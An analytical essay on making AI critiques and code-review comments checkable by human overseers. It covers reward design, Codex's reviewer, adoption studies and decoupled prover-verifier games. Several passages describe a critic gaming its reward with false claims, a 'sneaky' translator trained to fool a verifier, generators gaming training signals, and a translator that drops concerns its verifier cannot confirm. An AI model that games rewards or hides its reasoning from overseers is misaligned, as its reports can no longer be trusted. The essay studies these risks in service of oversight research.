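Human ratings and downstream improvement can have unequal influence on the reward even when each has a weight of 0.5. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 7 but give nearly every critique a 5 or a 6, while a revision either succeeds or fails. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the two ratings differ by only 0.17. At equal weights, a 6 adds 0.08 more to the reward than a 5, while a successful revision adds 0.5. The rating then only affects the ranking of critiques whose revisions have the same outcome, and its weight w would have to be about 0.86 for the two signals to count equally.

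GRPO standardises rewards within each group of critiques, but doing this after adding the signals leaves their relative influence unchanged. Standardising each signal before adding them would fix the imbalance, but it can also amplify noise. If four critiques receive ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, the last one gets a standardised score of +1.73, even if one rater gave the extra point arbitrarily. A critique would get the same score for producing the only successful revision among four.

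Products have a related problem if developers multiply D by the raw rating from 1 to 7. The worst rating then leaves D unchanged instead of reducing it to 0, so people can no longer use it to veto a critique.

### Rating clarity or testing it

Asking raters "How clear is this critique?" rewards critiques that seem clear. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the format people preferred was not the one they checked best, and the false warning about directory traversal would probably also be rated as clear. Combining such ratings with downstream improvement wouldn't reliably correct this, because the reviser may fix the real flaw anyway.

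Developers could instead test whether overseers judge the critique correctly within a fixed time. But if H were 1 for every correct judgement, the critic could score 1 by writing obviously false claims that everyone rejects. H should be 1 only if the claim is true and the overseer accepts it, and the critic should be penalized if the overseer accepts a false claim. This requires knowing which claims are true, so it would work best on programs with inserted bugs. Unlike CriticGPT's raters, the overseer must not see the bug's description.

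## What does legibility cost a critic, and can the cost be avoided?

A critic rewarded for claims that overseers can confirm within a fixed time has less freedom than one rewarded only for results. It may leave out a flaw that it can't demonstrate, or spend words on examples that a reviser doesn't need. The cost of legibility is what the critic loses in this way compared with an unconstrained critic of the same size, with the same amount of computation for training and for writing each critique. An experimenter could measure it in two ways:

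- cost in flaws found = F(free) − F(legible)
- cost in downstream improvement = D(free) − D(legible)

F is the share of known flaws that a critic reports, and D is its average downstream improvement. To compare F fairly, both critics should make false claims at the same rate. Otherwise, if developers had also told the legible critic to be more cautious, the flaws it missed through caution would be wrongly attributed to legibility.

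A critic's loss of recall differs from the legibility tax on solutions, such as the gap between 60% and 80% of problems solved in the original prover-verifier game. A solver that loses accuracy gives people more wrong answers, whereas a critic that loses recall leaves the answer unchanged and omits a warning. The omission matters to the overseer only if the overseer could have used the warning. Suppose a set of programs has 100 known flaws. An unconstrained critic reports 60, and overseers confirm 30 of them. A legible critic reports 50, and overseers confirm 40 of them, so they catch 10 more flaws even though the critic reports 10 fewer.

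No published study appears to have trained critics for legibility and tested them on people to measure what the critics lose. The nearest evidence from practice comes from an automated code reviewer whose developers chose to let it miss some bugs.

### A code reviewer that holds back

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are sets of changes a programmer proposes to a shared program. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only the answer it was critiquing, this reviewer can search the whole code base and run code.

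The developers gave up some recall for precision because programmers stop using a code reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. The reviewer's instructions set the balance, and they range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. CriticGPT's developers faced the same trade-off between precision and recall.

Better tools and training can improve both precision and recall. When GPT-5 could read the whole code base and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A later model, GPT-5.1-Codex, improved on GPT-5 in both respects. Measuring what a critic loses by being legible therefore requires holding the model and its tools constant. A cautious reviewer with good tools may find more bugs than an unrestricted one without them, even though its caution still makes it miss some.

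OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced software engineers rated the correctness and importance of comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which was trained in code review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's. Given a standard prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms.

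These ratings measure precision and importance, not legibility, and a comment can be right and important but take an hour to confirm. The ratings were also hard to make. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the written account, Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't own or maintain.

In a separate study, Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation the reviewer could use and tested it on problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the severe problems. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. With less computation, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

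The researchers point out that this test includes only problems people had already identified, so it can't show the full downside of legibility. If nobody could confirm a flaw from the earlier reviewer's comment, the flaw never entered the test, and a new reviewer that also failed to explain it would not score lower for it.

### The value of a comment in minutes

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post findings that maximise

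P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage that an incorrect one does. They give no values, but invented ones in minutes show how it works. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes and a false alarm costs 10. A comment that is 70% likely to be correct and takes 5 minutes to check is worth

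0.7 × 30 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 13 minutes

A comment that is 80% likely to be correct but takes 20 minutes to check is worth

0.8 × 30 − 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes

The extra 10 percentage points of precision add 4 minutes of value, but the slower check takes away 15. With these figures, a developer should accept a comment that is somewhat less likely to be right if it is much easier to check.

The formula also gives a threshold for posting a comment. Its value is positive when

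P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

A comment that takes 5 minutes to check is worth posting if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold is 75%. A reviewer that follows these thresholds will withhold many flaws that are hard to check, which lowers its recall. If it can show the same flaws with a failing input that takes a minute to run, it can report more of them, so greater legibility could raise recall in this setting.

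Whether a comment is worth posting also depends on the stakes. Trębacz recalls several occasions when she thought a comment on her old code was wrong, then found after an hour of close study that it was right. If a comment takes an hour to check and saves at most 30 minutes, it isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct. If it would prevent a failure that wastes ten hours, it needs only about an 11% chance of being correct. A correct comment about a typo in a personal research notebook may have negative value because it saves almost nothing.

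The formula assumes that somebody checks every comment and reaches the right conclusion. If people accept the first comment without checking it, C_verification drops to zero and the comment's apparent value rises from 13 to 18 minutes. But people will then act on false comments, which may waste much more time than dismissing them. If each false comment wastes 60 minutes, the value is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 3 minutes. A developer who estimated checking time from observed behaviour, and still assumed that a false alarm wastes 10 minutes, would favour comments that people accept blindly.

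There is also no term for what people conclude when the reviewer posts nothing. Suppose one pull request in five contains a serious bug, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of these bugs, a pull request without comments still has a 4.8% chance of containing one. If it catches 60%, the chance is 9.1%. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and that mistake does more harm as recall falls.

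Developers can sometimes make comments easier to check and find more problems at the same time. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes an update that lets teams write their own rules, which the reviewer can cite in its comments. In one example, a change renames an internal notification from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles, but other software that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification. If a comment cites the rule against such changes, the author can look up the rule.

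In OpenAI's own test, the reviewer found 98% of the rule violations it was required to find when it had the rules, and 58.3% when it didn't. The rules supplied information the reviewer had lacked, so the gain doesn't show that citing a source improves recall by itself. Srikanth also warns that broad rules easily lead to unnecessary comments. No one measured whether the citations helped people reject false comments.

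### What a code change proves

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors respond to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments with a code change. The rate is 53% for comments on human-written pull requests and 46% for comments on those written entirely by Codex. More than 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, but people who react to a comment may not be typical of those who read it. All of these figures come from the reviewer's developer.

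A code change doesn't prove that anyone checked the comment. Authors often use Codex to make the change, so they can give it the comment and accept the result without deciding whether the comment was right. They may also have changed the code for another reason. An author who leaves the code unchanged may have checked the comment, found it correct and decided that the problem can wait.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, use a stricter measure of whether developers adopt the replacement code that reviewers suggest. They count a suggestion as adopted only if the new code is closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody later reverts it, and the pull request is merged. In 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. AI reviewers' comments were also harder to read, scoring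 about 43 on a 100-point reading-ease scale, compared with 67 to 73 for people's comments.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, which covers comments of every kind and counts any code change in response. Codex wasn't among the seven AI reviewers that Zhong and colleagues analysed separately. Even their stricter measure only tracks what happened to the code, so it doesn't show whether a person understood the reason for the change.

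How often comments lead to code changes also depends on who writes them and who receives them. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that valid comments from people led to code changes in 60% of cases, while valid AI comments did so in 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool. The least experienced developers addressed comments five times as often as the most experienced. This may be because they had more to gain from the advice or because they were less able to tell when it was wrong, and the rate of code changes can't distinguish the two.

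Checking looks more common when people are asked about it directly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the 1,202 who described how they responded to AI comments, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. The figure doesn't show what share of comments they checked or whether their checks were accurate.

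The survey also suggests that AI review doesn't remove the burden of checking. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't. Developers with more code to review may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools are useless. Still, it suggests that any measure of a critic's value should include the time people spend checking its critiques.

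### Critics that may not dictate code

A developer might try to make critiques more useful to an overseer by stopping the critic from doing the reviser's work. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics under such a rule in *Steer, Don't Solve*. Their critics read a coding agent's work every five or ten steps, report errors such as repeating a failed command, and give one or two sentences of guidance. The critics are told not to write commands, propose code changes or say where in the code to look.

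The critics have 4 or 8 billion parameters and learned by imitating critiques from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. In a second training stage for the smaller critic, a model judge picked the best and worst of ten critiques for correctness and clarity. Clear guidance was specific and unambiguous enough for the agent to follow. For each of six agents, the best of the trained critics raised the share of tasks solved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

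To test whether the rule made critiques less helpful, Gandhi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on critiques that could include commands and code. They made the same comparison with Opus itself as the critic. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two agents solved.

| Critic and agent | No critic | High-level guidance only | Concrete actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
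| Trained 8B critic, Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Trained 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 25.2 | 24.6 |
| Opus 4.6, Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 26.8 | 40.6 |
| Opus 4.6, Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 38.2 | 48.0 |

The restriction did not measurably hurt the small critics. The restricted critic did slightly better, by six tasks with one agent and three with the other, but this could be chance. Opus lost 13.8 points with the first agent and 9.8 with the second, or 43% and 35% of its improvement without the restriction.

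Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to copying. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks where Opus could suggest code, at least 30% of the lines in the agent's final submission came directly from the critic. Under the restriction, this happened once. Opus could write better code than the agents it advised, so handing over solutions helped a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter critic was smaller than its agents and probably had few good solutions to offer.

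The comparison with Opus doesn't isolate the effect of banning concrete actions, because the restricted prompt also included instructions to keep critiques short, intervene only on clear evidence and assume by default that the agent was on track. The unrestricted runs also cost more per task, at $0.337 versus $0.267 for the first agent and $0.241 versus $0.172 for the second. Part of the lost performance may therefore come from fewer interventions or less computation.

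High-level guidance isn't necessarily more legible, either. A critique such as "The check has not been tested against hostile paths" would satisfy the rule but give the overseer of the file-opening function little to confirm. A rule meant to help overseers would ban finished repairs but still allow evidence such as failing inputs and line numbers.

Some of the trained critics' comments did contain evidence of this kind. In one task, an agent kept using a command that inserted another copy of the same method into a file. The critic pointed out the duplicates and told the agent to edit the file another way, and the agent went on to solve the task. An overseer could confirm the duplicates by opening the file. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test whether people could check the critiques, so their results show how much a restriction on content hurt performance but provide no evidence that it made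 the critiques more legible.

### Separate critics for models and for people

If critiques work best for models when they dictate code and for people when they show evidence, developers could train a separate critic for each audience. Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that the reward model used to train a code generator should not also be the reviewer that people see.

During training, a reward model can be over-sensitive, since missing a mistake is worse than raising a false alarm. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what a developer intended. A reviewer for people has to work with incomplete instructions and changing conventions, and people trust it less if it confidently misreads their intentions. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a generator may learn to score well on the training signal by producing overly cautious or stylised output,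 which would make the same model a worse reviewer.

Their argument is mainly about precision, context and trust, but it also applies to legibility. A critic that only a model reads can use shorthand and report every suspicion, without sacrificing recall to suit human readers. A separate critic that writes for people can then use its limited space for claims they can check.

The division also has a drawback, because the training-time critic affects what the generator learns, yet people have no readable account of its objections. If it penalises a sound coding habit for a mistaken reason, people may see only that the generator has stopped using it. The critique that people read may also omit a serious flaw that the over-sensitive critic found.

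Separate roles don't guarantee independent judgement either. Codex's generator and reviewer are the same model with different tasks, so they may miss the same flaws. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often authors act on comments about model-written and human-written code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ. A flaw that the model introduces when writing code and misses when reviewing it would not show up in that comparison.

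### The decoupled prover-verifier game

Kim and Lee propose another way to split the work, in which a second model rewrites the first model's output for the reader. They first train a solver only to reach correct answers to grade-school math problems, then freeze it and train a translator to turn each solution into one that a smaller verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong.

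The translator still has a sneaky role in the game, in which it argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that, at an equilibrium where the verifier commits first, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer. They also prove that the verifier at this equilibrium is sound and, by their looser definition, complete.

On 1,024 test problems, the decoupled system's translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time and the solver's originals 57.0%, a difference of one problem. The paper's reproduction of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, so decoupling avoided almost all of that game's loss of accuracy.

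Much of this follows from the design, because the translator sees the solver's final answer and is instructed to repeat it, which it did for 99.8% of test problems. The translator could therefore explain the answer poorly without lowering accuracy. The result shows that training for checkability didn't make the answers less accurate, but it provides little evidence about how checkable the explanations became.

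The comparison with the ordinary game also favours the decoupled system. Its translator could consult a finished solution, while the ordinary prover had to write its explanation without reasoning privately first. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy. A fairer baseline would let the ordinary prover reason privately before explaining, and give it the same total computation as the solver and translator.

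Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was becoming more robust. They also found that the faithful translator's explanations became shorter and more structured. But they didn't test any people, so the experiment isn't evidence that the cost of legibility for human readers has gone away.

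Another weakness of the reward is that it would give the largest penalty to a translation that exposed the solver's mistake, if the verifier scored it below average. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the training program standardises the verifier's scores for them. A below-average version earns −2. An above-average version with a standardised score of v′ earns v′ if the solver was right and −v′ if it was wrong. With four versions, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong solution earns more than one that the verifier finds less convincing than average.

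### Translating critiques

In a decoupled game for critiques, a critic would first write private notes in whatever form helps it find flaws. A translator would turn the notes into a critique for the overseer, and a small verifier would learn to accept true critiques and reject false ones. This could avoid the ban that reduced Opus's performance so much, because the private notes could contain complete repairs for a reviser to use. The approach is untested for critiques.

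Developers would first have to decide what the translator must preserve. The final answer to a mathematics problem is a number, so a program can check whether the translation preserves it. The nearest equivalent for a critique is its verdict, but a false critique can reach the right verdict, as the warning about directory traversal does. The translator therefore has to preserve the critique's specific claim, and recognising the same claim in different words usually requires a person or another model judge.

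With inserted bugs, developers could again test a failing input by running both versions of the program, but they would have to check the explanation separately.

### When the translation leaves out what the critic relied on

A translation can pass these tests and still omit something the overseer needs. In one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 126 for today and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator states the 42, calculates the 126 and gives the answer as 168, but leaves out the addition.

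The sneaky translator's solution to the same problem has the same two steps but ends with 126. The correct and false solutions differ only in the last line, and both omit the step that would show which is right. The translator had instructions to explain every step and make no logical leaps, but training allowed the omission, perhaps because the verifier could do the sum itself. Kim and Lee call the correct translation faithful because its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker condition than describing how the solver reached that answer.

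A reader can easily add 42 to 126, but may find it harder to recover information missing from a critique. Suppose a critic's private notes on the file-opening function make two points: the startswith() test lets /safedir_old/payroll.txt through, and symbolic links might also provide a way out if users can create them. The verifier can confirm only the first point from the code, so the translator learns to report only that one. Every sentence of the translated critique is then true and easy to check, but an overseer who sees commonpath in the revised function may accept it without learning that the critic had another concern.

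How much an omission matters depends on the claim. The translator can leave out whatever first made the critic suspect the startswith() test, because the failing path proves the flaw. No single example can prove that code has no flaws. If the critic approved a function because someone had written in a comment that a security team had reviewed it, a translation that correctly explains each line would hide the weak basis for the verdict.

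Developers could require the translator to carry over every finding and mark the ones it couldn't confirm. This would make critiques longer and give overseers more false suspicions to read. Giving overseers the private notes as well would let them investigate doubtful cases, though notes written without regard for readers might not help much.

Comparing the notes with the translation would at least show where flaws are lost. Suppose the notes identify 60 of 100 inserted bugs, the translations mention 48, and overseers confirm 40. The translator dropped 12 bugs, and the overseers failed to confirm another 8. To measure the full loss from translation, developers would also need to run an unconstrained critic with the computation that the translator used. If that critic found 65 bugs, the full loss would be 17 bugs rather than 12.

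This comparison can't detect a reason that the critic relied on but didn't write in its notes. To find such a reason, developers would have to change the code and run the critic again. For the approved function, they could delete only the comment about the security team. If the critic then reported a flaw, its earlier approval had depended on the comment, however convincing the translated explanation was.
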